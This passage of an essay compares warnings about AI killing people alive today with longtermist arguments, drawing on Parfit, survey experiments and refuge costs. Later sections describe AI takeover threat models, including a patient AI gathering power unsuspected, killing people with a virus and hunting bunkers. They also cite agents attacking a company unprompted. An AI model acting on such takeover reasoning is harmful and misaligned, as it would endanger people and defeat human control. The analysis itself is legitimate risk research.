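A commenter called Arepo thought the talk of existential risk before 2023, including Alexander's warning that readers themselves might die, had been the more dishonest. Arepo said effective altruists typically don't count a disaster as existential if more than about 0.01% of people, or 800,000 today, survive. A disaster that killed 99.9% of humanity would almost certainly kill the reader, but because it would leave eight million survivors, a longtermist might give it little attention. Arepo thought Zabel, too, wanted to change how people presented the work and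 not the work itself.

The philosopher Émile Torres made a broader criticism in *The Dangerous Ideas of "Longtermism" and "Existential Risk"*, before the funders changed their names. Torres argued that "existential risk" refers to the loss of humanity's "potential", though most people who hear the term think of a threat to human lives. Bostrom and others take that potential to include settling space and creating vast numbers of simulated people. This definition is why Jaan Tallinn, a major funder of the field, could say in 2020 that climate change wouldn't be an existential risk without runaway warming. Torres also quoted Bostrom's description of a recoverable collapse of civilisation as "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind".

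Torres is right about the definition, and a funder who says "existential risk" to the public should expect people to misunderstand it. "Global catastrophic risk" is a better term because it covers events that endanger billions, whether or not civilisation recovers. But it suggests a wider range of work than Open Philanthropy was doing. Its list of programmes under that heading included AI and biosecurity but not climate change or nuclear war. Those look like priorities left over from longtermism, though Open Philanthropy's preference for causes that other donors neglect could also explain them. It didn't hide where the portfolio came from, since its glossary gives the old name and defines existential risk in terms of long-term potential.

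A longtermist can also reply that an argument may be sound even if it isn't what moves the person making it. A mayor who wants a cycle path because she loves cycling can truthfully tell the council that it will prevent road deaths, and the council can check that claim against the accident figures. Likewise, the soundness of the present-people argument doesn't depend on what the advocate thinks about the distant future.

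Listeners can't check estimates of AI risk the way the council checks accident figures, so it helps them to know whether an advocate would still think the work worthwhile if only living people counted. Donors to a fund need to know more, because they also trust its managers with choices they will never see. Giving What We Can's page mentioned both people living today and the long-term future, but Townsend was more informative in a forum comment, telling donors that their money might go to projects only a longtermist would choose.

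## Public warnings addressed to everyone alive

People who fear for future generations and people who fear for their own lives can sign the same warning if it names a danger without saying whom it would harm. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published such a warning, a single 22-word sentence asking the world to make reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Toby Ord also signed the statement.

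The Center for AI Safety kept its *Statement on AI Risk* short on purpose. In the preamble, it explained that people can find it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks from AI, and that a succinct statement might help them do so. It also wanted to create common knowledge, so that each worried expert would know that many others were worried and that the others knew it too. A longer text would have done this less well, since every added claim gives somebody a reason not to sign. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told the Australian broadcaster ABC that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are" (Vincent, *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*).

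In the press release, Hendrycks gave reasons that a person could accept without caring about distant centuries, and he did not mention children or future generations. He said that the public had not been thinking about pandemics before Covid-19. He also argued that the world had cooperated to reduce the risk of nuclear war and should put the same effort into AI. He mentioned immediate risks such as misinformation and malicious use, then said that future systems might threaten human existence.

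The comparisons probably made the sentence easier to sign, but they also made it less exact. Bruce Schneier, a security expert who signed it, later wrote that he had focused on pandemics and nuclear war rather than the word "extinction". A pandemic or a nuclear war would probably leave survivors, so a reader may conclude that AI could cause a very large disaster of a familiar type, short of extinction. That difference matters little to someone worried about her own life, but a longtermist would consider it the main point.

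### A book title and a proposed ban

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares put the argument about people alive today in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. "It" is superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. "Everyone" includes the reader and her children, so a reader who believes the title doesn't need to consider anyone born later. She also doesn't have to multiply a small probability by a large number of people, as Alexander's readers did.

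Nanda had asked newcomers to accept only a 1% chance of extinction, but the title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes a much stronger claim. A reader who thinks superintelligence has a 10% chance of killing everyone must disagree with it, even though Lifland used a 10% risk when he found AI safety cheaper per life saved than malaria nets. Ben Goertzel, a veteran AGI researcher, calls the book's thesis "extremely incorrect" in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"* (2026). Bostrom replied in his 2026 paper that everyone also dies if nobody builds superintelligence.

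A 1% risk justifies funding safety research and perhaps going more slowly, but if the title is true, nobody should build superintelligence with anything like today's methods. These policies differ because of the probability, not because of how much future people count.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of technology, released a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. According to the institute's list of its open letters, the ban would last until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that superintelligence could be built safely and controllably. According to The Daily Beast's *Godfathers of AI warn superintelligence could trigger human extinction*, more than 2,000 people had signed by the day of release. They included Hinton, Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the former White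 House strategist Steve Bannon. The fears behind the statement included "potential human extinction".

Only living people can give public buy-in, so it suits a warning addressed to them. But it gives less protection to people born later, because the public might knowingly accept the kind of lock-in that MacAskill feared.

The statement had 134,015 signatures when the institute compiled its list. An earlier letter, which the institute organised with the Elders, a group of former statesmen, had 2,672. It asked world leaders for "long-view leadership on existential threats". The difference of about 50 to one is weak evidence about which wording works, because the two texts asked for different things and celebrities backed the ban.

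### The employees' letter

In July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. The signatories wrote that progress might accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They did not mention death, extinction, children or future generations. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that more than 1,200 people had signed, including senior executives. In an early count, 9.8% of staff had signed at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and its AI company DeepMind.

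That count appears in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, which also defends the letter's vague wording. He thinks the drafters did well to ask for preparation instead of an immediate slowdown, to say "pacing" instead of "pause", and to leave out the full extent of the danger. This let people sign regardless of how large they believed the risk was. He would have gone further, but he thought a more explicit letter would have attracted fewer signatures or less important ones.

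Soares objected that the letter was "softpedaling". It opens with the claim that AI could bring a dramatically better future but that this "is not guaranteed". Soares thought this a strange way to describe a disagreement between experts who put the chance of destroying civilisation at 2–20% and others who put it above 90%. If engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, he wrote, it would be closed immediately. He also disliked the phrase "emerging risks". He suspected that the public would take it to mean AI models breaking out of a company's systems and hacking other firms, while many signatories would mean machines that replace humanity.

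Mowshowitz agreed that the phrase was ambiguous and thought it should be. He seems to be right about this request, because tools for slowing down are worth having whether the danger is a wave of cyberattacks or the death of everyone. The ambiguity would matter more once governments had the tools and had to decide how long to use them, because someone worried about extinction may want a much longer slowdown than someone worried about cyberattacks.

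The signatories included people who had disagreed about ethics. Barak, who rejects longtermism, signed as an employee of OpenAI, and Nanda signed as an employee of Google DeepMind. Nanda had once wanted to introduce AI risk as a threat to people's lives, but his comment on the letter was milder. He wrote that coordinating a change of pace might be needed and would be hard, so it required preparation.

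Some of his colleagues were blunter. Akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a copy of the signatory list made on the day of release, includes 70 public comments. Most are about speed, competition between companies, or the lack of any way to coordinate, but at least four refer to survival or death. Patryk Grzelak of Anthropic wrote that technology shouldn't require "a leap of faith for our continued survival", and his colleague Elizabeth Edwards-Appell called the industry's present course "insane and suicidal". Klaudia Krawiecka of Meta wrote that "we owe future generations" a technology introduced with care. She assumes those generations will exist, so she is not making Bostrom's argument about lives that never happen.

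Jacob Coxon of Anthropic also signed the July letter. In September he resigned and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives", in posts that 100 million people saw, according to Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026). By Goertzel's summary, Coxon claimed that the people who build AI privately believe it could kill us all by the end of the decade. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger had signed the letter too. It did not mention death, but within two months both men were publicly agreeing that lives were at stake, so its calm wording is a poor guide to what its signatories feared.

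### Amodei's appeal to patients

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed both the 2023 statement and the 2026 letter, but in between he became wary of some of the language people used about extinction. *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) criticises "doomerism", by which Amodei means both believing that doom is inevitable and thinking about AI risk in a quasi-religious way. In his view, some of the least sensible voices became the most prominent in 2023 and 2024, and they made a backlash inevitable by using off-putting language that recalled religion or science fiction and by demanding extreme measures without enough evidence.

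Amodei's call for a slowdown, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), begins with people who are ill. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei himself survived an early-stage cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He then lists the risks of losing control of AI, of its use in cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and of serious economic disruption.

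The disaster Amodei describes in most detail is much smaller than extinction. Earlier in 2026, a group of AI agents at OpenAI attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being asked to. Amodei worries that within 6–12 months a more capable group with similar faults could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, a small fraction of what Covid-19 cost the United States. He adds that the damage would continue to grow if AI became more powerful without proper safeguards.

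He also explained that he had not supported a slowdown in 2023 because models then were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour, so he saw little use for the extra time. By 2026 he thought that even a year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His argument depends on what researchers could do with the time, and longtermists and cancer patients could accept it equally easily.

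*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) begins with Amodei's early career in biology and his hope of treating diseases that had affected his family. He argues that a complete halt is infeasible and undesirable, partly because of AI's benefits. If AI could cure people now living, they could lose from a long pause, which gives him a reason to limit the delay as well as a reason to care about safety. The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, mentions only the danger of building AI.

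| Warning | Danger named | Whose interests it invokes |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety, 2023 | Extinction | Nobody's in particular |
| Title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, 2025 | Death of everyone | Everyone alive at the time |
| Superintelligence statement, 2025 | Extinction, among others | The living public, whose support is a condition |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | AI that people cannot understand or control | Society in general |
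| Coxon's posts, September 2026 | Death | "Our lives" |
| Amodei's essays, autumn 2026 | Loss of control, misuse | Living people, especially the sick |

### What people liked in message tests

Alexander assumed that a threat to readers' own lives would move them more than an appeal to their descendants. MacAskill's evidence against him came from Rethink Priorities' message tests. In his comment on *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"*, MacAskill reported that educated members of the public had reacted about equally well to longtermism and to existential risk. He described the three messages that did best:

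- Covid-19 had shown how much damage an unforeseen event can do, so we should prepare for pandemics and for other risks to humanity's long-term future.
- Any one threat may be unlikely in a given year, but the odds that your children or grandchildren will face one are uncomfortably high.
- We should ensure a good future for our grandchildren and also for their grandchildren.

All three refer to a time beyond the reader's own life, which is some evidence against Alexander's claim. But that time is much nearer than the far future longtermists consider. The grandchildren of our grandchildren may be born about a century from now, and many people who have never heard of longtermism already care what the world will be like for them. Nobody in these tests had to decide whether a person in the year 30,000 matters as much as a neighbour.

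The arithmetic behind the message about children and grandchildren also applies to the reader. Ord's estimate of a one-in-six existential risk over a century is equivalent to a constant risk of about 0.18% a year, or about 10% over 60 years. A reader aged 20 can expect to live through most of those 60 years, so the testers could have replaced "your children or grandchildren" with "you" and kept everything else the same. That would have tested Alexander's idea much better than comparing messages that differ in several ways at once.

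Rethink Priorities also compared names for the danger. "Global catastrophic risk" and "long-term risk" did best, a fair amount better than "existential risk". This result doesn't clearly favour either side, because "existential risk", Alexander's preferred phrase, did worse than both "long-term risk" and "global catastrophic risk", which Open Philanthropy adopted in 2023 partly to show that the danger was near.

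None of the tested messages was about AI. The closest was a survey question about how much the government should prepare for each of about ten risks, and AI came last. MacAskill didn't think this meant much, and the result is now dated because he wrote before the release of ChatGPT. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety cited a poll in which 61% of Americans said that AI threatened humanity's future. The two questions are too different to show how far opinion had moved. People who worry about "humanity's future" might be thinking of their own deaths, their grandchildren's lives, or nothing specific.

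MacAskill gave no sample sizes or effect sizes, so readers can't tell how large the differences were or whether they could have arisen by chance. He was also cautious about average reactions to a message, which may describe very few of the people who heard it. He pointed out that listeners to two similar podcasts can respond to quite different messages, and that people may welcome concern for "future generations" but recoil from concern for "the unborn".

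### Concern about present harms

The AI researchers Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun both regarded talk of extinction as a distraction from problems that are already visibly harming people. Hendrycks had tried to avoid this objection in 2023 by calling for action on both extinction risk and present harms.

The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the objection in survey experiments, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). People who read about catastrophic risks became more concerned about them without becoming less concerned about present harms. This is good news for anyone who wants to warn the public about extinction, but the experiments measured only individuals' concerns. One subject could still displace another in legislatures, which have limited time, and in newspapers, which have limited space.

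### From liking a message to acting on it

People can like a message and do nothing about it. Nick Laing expected this when he commented on Zabel's memo, but tests in which people rate a sentence can't show whether he was right. A pleasant message about grandchildren might get higher ratings than a frightening one about the reader's own death but lead to fewer donations, or it might do better on both. Signatures are slightly better evidence because signing is an action, but it requires very little of most people, and nobody knows how many would have signed a different text.

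Few studies have directly compared warnings that AI could kill people alive today with appeals to future generations. A fair test would give randomly assigned groups the same facts about AI, the same probability of disaster and the same request, and vary only who is said to be at risk. One group would read about the danger to themselves and everyone they know, another about the danger to their grandchildren, and a third about the many future generations who might never live. Researchers would then count donations or letters to legislators, preferably some weeks later, when the first reaction had worn off.

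Such a test needs many more people than an opinion survey, because few readers will act on a message. If 5% of readers write to a legislator after one message and 6% after another, researchers would need about 8,000 people per message to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of significance. The test would still cost little compared with what funders now spend on AI safety.

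Even that experiment would not settle MacAskill's main worry. A warning about readers' own deaths could prompt the most letters this year and still give those readers no reason to write again once the danger receded.

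## Whether killing everyone is much worse than killing nearly everyone

Someone who worries only about her own survival has almost as much reason to fear a disaster that kills 99% of people as one that kills everybody. In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) compared how bad three outcomes would be: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people would see the biggest difference between peace and the war that kills 99%, but he believed the difference between killing 99% and killing everyone was "very much greater".

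With eight billion people alive, the war that kills 99% of them causes 7.92 billion deaths and leaves 80 million survivors. Killing the survivors adds 80 million deaths, 1% of the total. If only living people count, ensuring that 1% survive is therefore worth fairly little. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a catastrophe that would kill everyone, and a plan would guarantee that 1% of people survive it. The plan saves eight million people in expectation, the same number as lowering the chance of the catastrophe from 10% to 9.9%.

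Parfit was thinking about what the survivors could go on to do. The Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation is only a few thousand years old. If that possible history were a single day, the first 10,000 years would take less than a second. On an impersonal view, extinction could be by far the largest loss of the three outcomes.

Parfit expected two different groups to agree with him. Classical utilitarians would regret the loss of future happiness. Others, who see little value in a mere sum of happiness but care about science, art and progress towards a just world, would regret the loss of future achievements in these areas. In a later talk, Parfit called person-affecting principles deeply mistaken, because they imply that it would be no worse if we all chose to have no children and so ended human history.

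### How much the future has to count

Parfit's ranking doesn't require the enormous numbers in Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste", but it does require the survivors to recover. Let V be the badness of humanity having no future, measured in deaths, and let p be the chance that the survivors of the 99% war rebuild. The losses are then:

- from peace to 99% dead: 7.92 billion + (1 − p) × V
- from 99% dead to everyone dead: 0.08 billion + p × V

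The second loss is larger if (2p − 1) × V is more than 7.84 billion. If recovery is certain, V has to exceed 7.84 billion deaths, which is slightly less than one generation the size of today's population. If the chance of recovery is 75%, V has to exceed about 15.7 billion, or two such generations. A person could give the entire future that much weight without being close to accepting strong longtermism.

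If the chance of recovery is 50% or less, no value of V is large enough, because the war that kills 99% destroys at least half of the expected future. Nanda thought it plausible that something that killed 99% of people could lead to extinction. A longtermist who agrees has more reason to prevent such wars and not to treat them as a lesser problem.

### What the public thinks

Parfit's guess about most people went untested for 35 years. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested a version of his comparison on members of the public in Britain and the United States. They replaced 99% with 80% to make humanity's recovery more believable, and "a nuclear war" with "a catastrophe". Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked them in that order, from best to worst,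 then said whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third.

The researchers randomly gave each participant one of five descriptions. One group read only the outcomes. A second read a version in which the victims were zebras, and a third read one in which the catastrophe made people unable to have children instead of killing them. A fourth read the outcomes with a reminder to consider the long-term consequences, including that humanity could recover from the smaller catastrophe but not from extinction. The last group read that, if humanity survived, it would eventually enjoy a very long future without war, crime or sadness.

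The table gives the share who thought the difference between 80% and 100% was greater, among those who ranked the outcomes in the expected order.

| Description | British public (1,251 people) | US public (855) | Oxford students (196) | People who put existential risk first (71) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare outcomes | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | – | – |
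| Reminder of long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Parfit was right about what most people think, at least when they get no prompting. Schubert and colleagues concluded that participants felt strongly for the victims and so focused on immediate deaths. If only those deaths count, killing the first 80% of people is four times as bad as killing the last 20%. The zebra results fit this explanation, since people presumably feel less for zebras. The sterilisation results fit it less well, because the American increase from 19% to 29% narrowly missed statistical significance.

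The effect of the reminder is harder to interpret, because participants read in bold type what they should think about, and some may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. Even so, half of the British participants and most of the Americans who read it thought the deaths of the first 80% made the greater difference. The description of a very good future changed more minds, but it had participants assume a future that no real catastrophe plan can guarantee. In a separate survey of 183 Americans, the average participant expected the future to be only about as good as the present.

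The researchers ran the American and Oxford replications themselves, and no other group appears to have repeated the comparison. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) retested only the simpler question of whether extinction would be bad. In two American samples and one Chinese sample, between 66% and 70% of participants said it would, compared with 78% in the 2019 survey. Most of the rest called it neither good nor bad.

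Their results also complicate Nanda's plan to persuade newcomers with a 1% risk. About three-quarters of participants already put the chance of extinction this century, from any cause, at 1% or more, and the American median was 5%. But when Americans ranked eight public issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. In one survey, the median American said the chance of extinction would have to be 30% before preventing it became society's highest priority. A 5% chance of eight billion deaths is 400 million expected deaths, so these people weren't ranking causes by expected deaths either.

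### Refuges and who should pay for them

The comparison matters most for spending that helps a few people survive, such as spending on refuges. These are large, well-stocked shelters whose occupants could live through a catastrophe and rebuild civilisation. Shulman and Thornley class refuges as "pure longtermist goods", meaning they improve humanity's long-term prospects but do little for people now alive.

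By a rough calculation, refuges would do little for people alive today. Suppose the US government spends $1.65 billion a year, or $5 per American, for ten years on refuges for 10,000 people. Ord's 3% risk from engineered pandemics over the century is about 0.3% per decade. If every one of those pandemics would otherwise kill everyone, the refuges would save 30 living people in expectation, at $550 million each. That is 55 times the government's usual limit of $10 million per life. But if the occupants managed to rebuild civilisation half the time, the refuges would also lower existential risk by 0.15 percentage points, which a longtermist would consider very good value for the money.

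Estimates of the cost of saving a life can hide this difference. Lifland later noted that his range of $125 to $1,250 for existential risk in general deserved a moderate penalty, because the underlying estimate relied substantially on measures such as refuges, which wouldn't stop most people from dying.

Shulman and Thornley would have governments spend only as much on refuges as citizens are willing to pay. They would expand the cost-benefit test to include what people would pay to uphold their moral commitments. In one precedent, the US Department of Justice counted what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do. In another, an appeals court rejected a measure of environmental damage because it left out the value people place on wilderness they may never visit.

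Economists can justify leaving such payments out because people who care about their neighbours' benefits also care about their neighbours' taxes, and the two concerns cancel out if everyone shares the cost. Shulman and Thornley reply that future generations won't pay for today's refuges, so no cost to them offsets their benefit. They think $5 a year from each American would be enough to build extensive refuges.

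They are optimistic that longtermists could persuade people to pay, and they cite the British results above, in which a reminder raised agreement with Parfit from 23% to 50%. But a changed answer to a philosophical question is weak evidence that someone would pay, even if the contribution is only $5. In one of Coleman and colleagues' experiments, with 1,000 Americans, half of the participants first considered a risk to a city of a million people. The median chance of extinction at which this group would make it the top priority was 9.5%, compared with 20% for the other participants. The two groups did not detectably differ in how they would divide resources between extinction and issues such as healthcare.

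### Pandemics and nuclear war compared with AI takeover

A longtermist and someone who counts only living people can disagree widely about how much preventing nuclear war matters. On Ord's estimates, preventing a full-scale war would save billions of living people in nearly every case, but it would save humanity's long-term future in only about one case in fifty. But Shulman and Thornley point out that a war could also leave humanity more vulnerable to other dangers or change which societies shape the future.

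Recovery plans differ in whom they help. Smoke from burning cities could block sunlight and ruin harvests for years, and one estimate puts the expected deaths from the resulting famine at 5.5 billion. Emergency food production would save many of those people, so both sides should want it, whereas a sealed shelter with seeds and engineering manuals would save hardly any of them.

On pandemics, longtermists and people who count only the near term are more likely to disagree about refuges than about prevention. Vaccines, protective equipment and early detection protect everyone, and Alexander noted in *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"* that the average biosecurity project backed by two longtermist funds aimed to prevent pandemics. But a pathogen that killed nearly everyone might miss an isolated group, whose survival could determine whether humanity had a future. In a comment on the same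 post, MacAskill doubted that the two camps agree on what is best to do, and thought any agreement could easily end as more money went into existential risk. Refuges are a likely point of disagreement once governments have paid for the best preventive measures.

A refuge offers much less protection against an AI takeover than against a virus, because a hostile AI system could search for a bunker, cut off its supplies or wait for its occupants to come out. Even if they survived, the system could stop them from rebuilding. Research that prevents a takeover protects both the eight billion people alive today and their descendants, so the value of saving the last 1% seldom affects which AI safety projects to fund. One exception is a pathogen that terrorists design with AI, against which a refuge would help as much as in any other pandemic. Another is a takeover that leaves most people alive but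 without power, which is a different kind of loss.

This is one reason the present-people argument suits AI better than the other dangers. Nanda found it easier to see how AI could cause extinction than how a pandemic could. He observed that killing literally everyone is very hard, since it means reaching Australian farmers, the crews of nuclear submarines, and people in bunkers and in space.

### Reasons to care about the last survivors

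Many people, most obviously parents, care about the future without thinking it outweighs everything else. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), an economics paper, models how people respond to the risk of their own death and to the risk of human extinction. Having children can partly make up for the risk of dying but not for the risk of extinction, because extinction would kill the children too. Parents therefore have a reason to worry about a catastrophe in 2080, even though they may be dead by then.

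Concern for one's own children gives little reason to think extinction is much worse than near-extinction. In a catastrophe that kills 99% of people at random, each child has a 99% chance of dying, and killing the survivors too adds only one percentage point. The same holds for someone who cares about everyone alive when the catastrophe happens, including people not yet born, but doesn't regret lives that never begin. She has more reason to prevent a later catastrophe than someone who cares only about people alive today, but the last 1% of people are still only one hundredth of the deaths she wants to prevent.

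Ord gives a reason based on humanity's past. In *The Precipice* he draws on Edmund Burke's idea of society as a partnership between generations, and in his comments on Shulman and Thornley's draft he described an unbroken chain of 10,000 generations. Someone moved by this may feel a duty not to belong to the generation that breaks the chain. A war that left survivors would damage the chain without breaking it. The duty doesn't grow with the number of people who might live in other galaxies, so it need not justify unlimited sacrifice. Ord would call someone who feels this duty a longtermist, although she might give no weight to how many future people there could be.

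Another reason to think extinction would be much worse is the loss of human achievements, a reason Parfit attributed to people who don't care about sums of happiness. Coghlan, in *What's The Worst That Could Happen?*, thinks Parfit relied too heavily on progress in ethics. He would add art, science, medicine and the variety of human cultures, and he thinks losing all this would be terrible even if nobody ever surpassed Bach or Shakespeare. He also gives the utilitarian R. M. Hare's objection that such things are personal ideals, which matter only because people have preferences about them. On Hare's view, their loss wouldn't matter in a world without people. The public seems closer to Coghlan. The reasons that Coleman and colleagues' participants endorsed most strongly included the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who die.

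The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that extinction would be bad for the living even if it shortened nobody's life. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), he asks readers to imagine that they will live out their normal lives but that the Earth will be destroyed 30 days after their deaths. He also considers a world in which everyone has become infertile, so that humanity dies out without anyone's life being cut short. He expects that many people in that world would lose interest in what they were doing. A cancer researcher whose results might take decades would have little reason to continue, and Scheffler suspects that even activities with no such goal would come to seem less worthwhile. He concludes that our projects depend more than we realise on other people living after us.

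Scheffler's argument fits a person-affecting view, because the people who lose their sense of purpose already exist. It works best for an extinction that people see coming. If an AI system killed everyone in an afternoon, nobody would have time to find their work pointless. A defender could answer that a project fails when nobody is left to continue it, and that this failure is bad for the person who started it even if she never finds out. A person-affecting argument for saving a remnant of humanity from a sudden disaster depends on this disputed claim about what makes a life go well.

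Alexander offered no theory of this kind. When he told Lifland that extinction seemed "extra bad" to him, he was describing an intuition that it is worse than the number of deaths alone would make it. He didn't say how much worse, but by the calculation above, he would agree with Parfit only if the extra badness were equivalent to at least about 7.84 billion deaths, assuming that the survivors are sure to recover.

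### Which view do advocates hold?

In Schubert and colleagues' sample of people who put existential risk first, 24 of the 28 who answered the bare question agreed with Parfit. The researchers recruited them through an effective altruism newsletter and social media groups, before the present-people argument became common, so the sample probably leaves out many people who came to AI safety because they feared for their own lives. But several people who later made the argument were known to care about more than the deaths. Shulman and Thornley are sympathetic to longtermism, and Zabel openly accepted it. AISafetyIsNotLongtermist thought AI safety would come first if the future counted for two to ten times as much as the present. Even twice as much is more than enough to agree with Parfit if recovery is likely.

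Nanda is the clearest exception. He wrote that the distinction between killing almost everyone and killing everyone matters a lot to longtermists but that "I personally don't care as much". He thought the collapse of civilisation was bad enough to be worth spending a career trying to prevent, whether or not it was permanent. He gives some weight to people in the near future, so he does care about what comes after a catastrophe, but he mostly lacks the extra concern that Alexander described.

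The two men could recommend the same AI safety research for years without noticing this difference. They would be more likely to notice it if a donor asked whether to spend a billion dollars on vaccines, which might save many thousands of people now alive, or on a refuge, which would probably save none of them.

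## AI catastrophes that most people survive

An AI takeover could leave nearly everyone alive and still end human control of the future for good. A pandemic that terrorists designed with AI could kill most people but leave enough survivors to rebuild. The table sorts AI catastrophes by whether most living people die and whether humanity permanently loses its long-run future.

| | Humanity loses its long-run future | Humanity keeps its long-run future |
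|---|---|---|
| Most living people die | AI systems kill everyone | A pathogen designed with AI kills 90% of people, and the survivors rebuild |
| Most living people survive | AI systems rule for ever over people they keep alive | Rogue AI agents disable much of the internet for months before engineers stop them |

Someone who counts only deaths among people now alive would rank extinction worst and the pandemic almost as bad. She would put permanent AI rule far below both, perhaps level with the internet failure. If she also cares how well people live, her ranking of AI rule will depend on how the AI systems treat people. A longtermist would put permanent AI rule close to extinction, the pandemic well below both, and the internet failure last.

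The two rankings can differ even more than this. One commenter on *Announcing: Existential Choices Debate Week* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, thought that on purely longtermist grounds an AI takeover that spared most people would be somewhat worse than the destruction of all life on Earth. If Earth were dead, aliens might settle the galaxies that hostile AI systems would otherwise take, and the commenter expected aliens to share more of our values than those systems would. Anyone who counts only people alive today would have to reject that ranking, because most of them would survive the takeover.

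### Would a takeover kill everyone?

Yudkowsky and Soares titled their book about superintelligent AI *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, finds near-certain extinction implausible. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), he estimates that a takeover would kill about half of the people now living, on average, with a 25% chance of extinction. He defines a takeover as AI systems seizing effectively all power against their developers' intentions. He counts people as dead if the AI changes them against their will in a way they would consider as bad as death. He warns that the subject is very speculative and that he wrote the notes quickly.

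Greenblatt considers three ways in which people might die. In the first, the AI builds factories and power plants so fast that it boils the oceans or takes the Earth apart for materials. An AI with no reason to spare people would kill everyone as a side effect. But moving people into shelters would probably delay the expansion by less than a month, and Greenblatt estimates that by sparing them the AI would give up well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach.

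He thinks there is about an 85% chance that the AI would have some slight reason to keep people alive. It might care a little about them, or expect a reward from someone else who does. That could be an alien civilisation it meets later, or a distant party it can never contact but can still bargain with by predicting its choices, an idea called acausal trade. He allows a 20% chance that a slight reason wouldn't be enough, because the AI is impatient, is racing rival AIs, or never gets round to such a small priority. Multiplying 85% by 80% gives a chance of about 70% that a slight reason exists and is enough. After also allowing for stronger motives and for AIs that don't want to expand quickly, he estimates a 25% chance that industrial expansion kills a large share of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

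The AI might also kill people to gain or keep power, and failed takeover attempts could cause many deaths. If industrial expansion doesn't cause extinction, Greenblatt expects the struggle for power to kill about 25% of people on average, with a 5% chance of killing everyone. Finally, the AI might want people dead, or want to remake them. He gives this an 8% chance of causing many deaths and a 4% chance of causing extinction. Altogether, he puts the chance of extinction at 25% and expects about 35% of people to die in the other cases, so on average he expects 51% of people to die.

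Many readers thought this was too optimistic. One commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* objected that caring slightly about something doesn't mean spending a small share of your resources on it. A shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of her money on apples. An AI that mildly preferred to keep people alive might likewise prefer the extra galaxy it could reach by not delaying to spare them. Greenblatt replied that he meant the kind of caring that involves accepting small sacrifices when they come up. He said even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy. This shows that minds can care in that way, but not that training will produce an AI that does.

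Another commenter doubted that trade would protect people. Some aliens might trade for a free and thriving humanity, but others might prefer a paused digital copy or a pleasant zoo. The AI could then satisfy those aliens without letting anyone live as they wished.

Greenblatt bases his estimate of deaths during the takeover itself partly on human coups, which usually kill few people. Commenters pointed out that coup leaders need people to rule over, whereas an AI with enough robots does not. An AI only a little more capable than humanity as a whole would also have to worry about people launching missiles or building a rival AI, and it could remove those threats by killing people with a virus. Greenblatt answered that an AI could gather power gradually, and that mass killing along the way might provoke a stronger response. His answer works for a patient AI that people don't suspect, but less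 well for one that fears discovery or a competitor.

One reader also thought a death toll near half of humanity was unlikely, and compared takeovers with fatal airliner accidents, roughly half of which kill everyone on board. The reader argued that people would fight back if the oceans were about to boil, so they would either stop the AI or give it a reason to exterminate them. This reader's estimates implied that a takeover would kill 89% of people on average. Greenblatt raised his own estimate, from 25% to 35%, of the chance that industrial expansion kills most people. But he is not the only one who expects many takeovers to leave billions alive. A reply to *But why would the AI kill us?* put the chance of billions of deaths in a takeover closer to 50% than 99%.

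### What a lower death toll changes

Greenblatt thinks that moderate disagreements about the death toll, even over whether 25% or 90% of people would die, shouldn't change what most people do. That is true for a longtermist, because if a takeover prevents a quadrillion future lives, sparing four billion living people reduces the loss by only 0.0004%.

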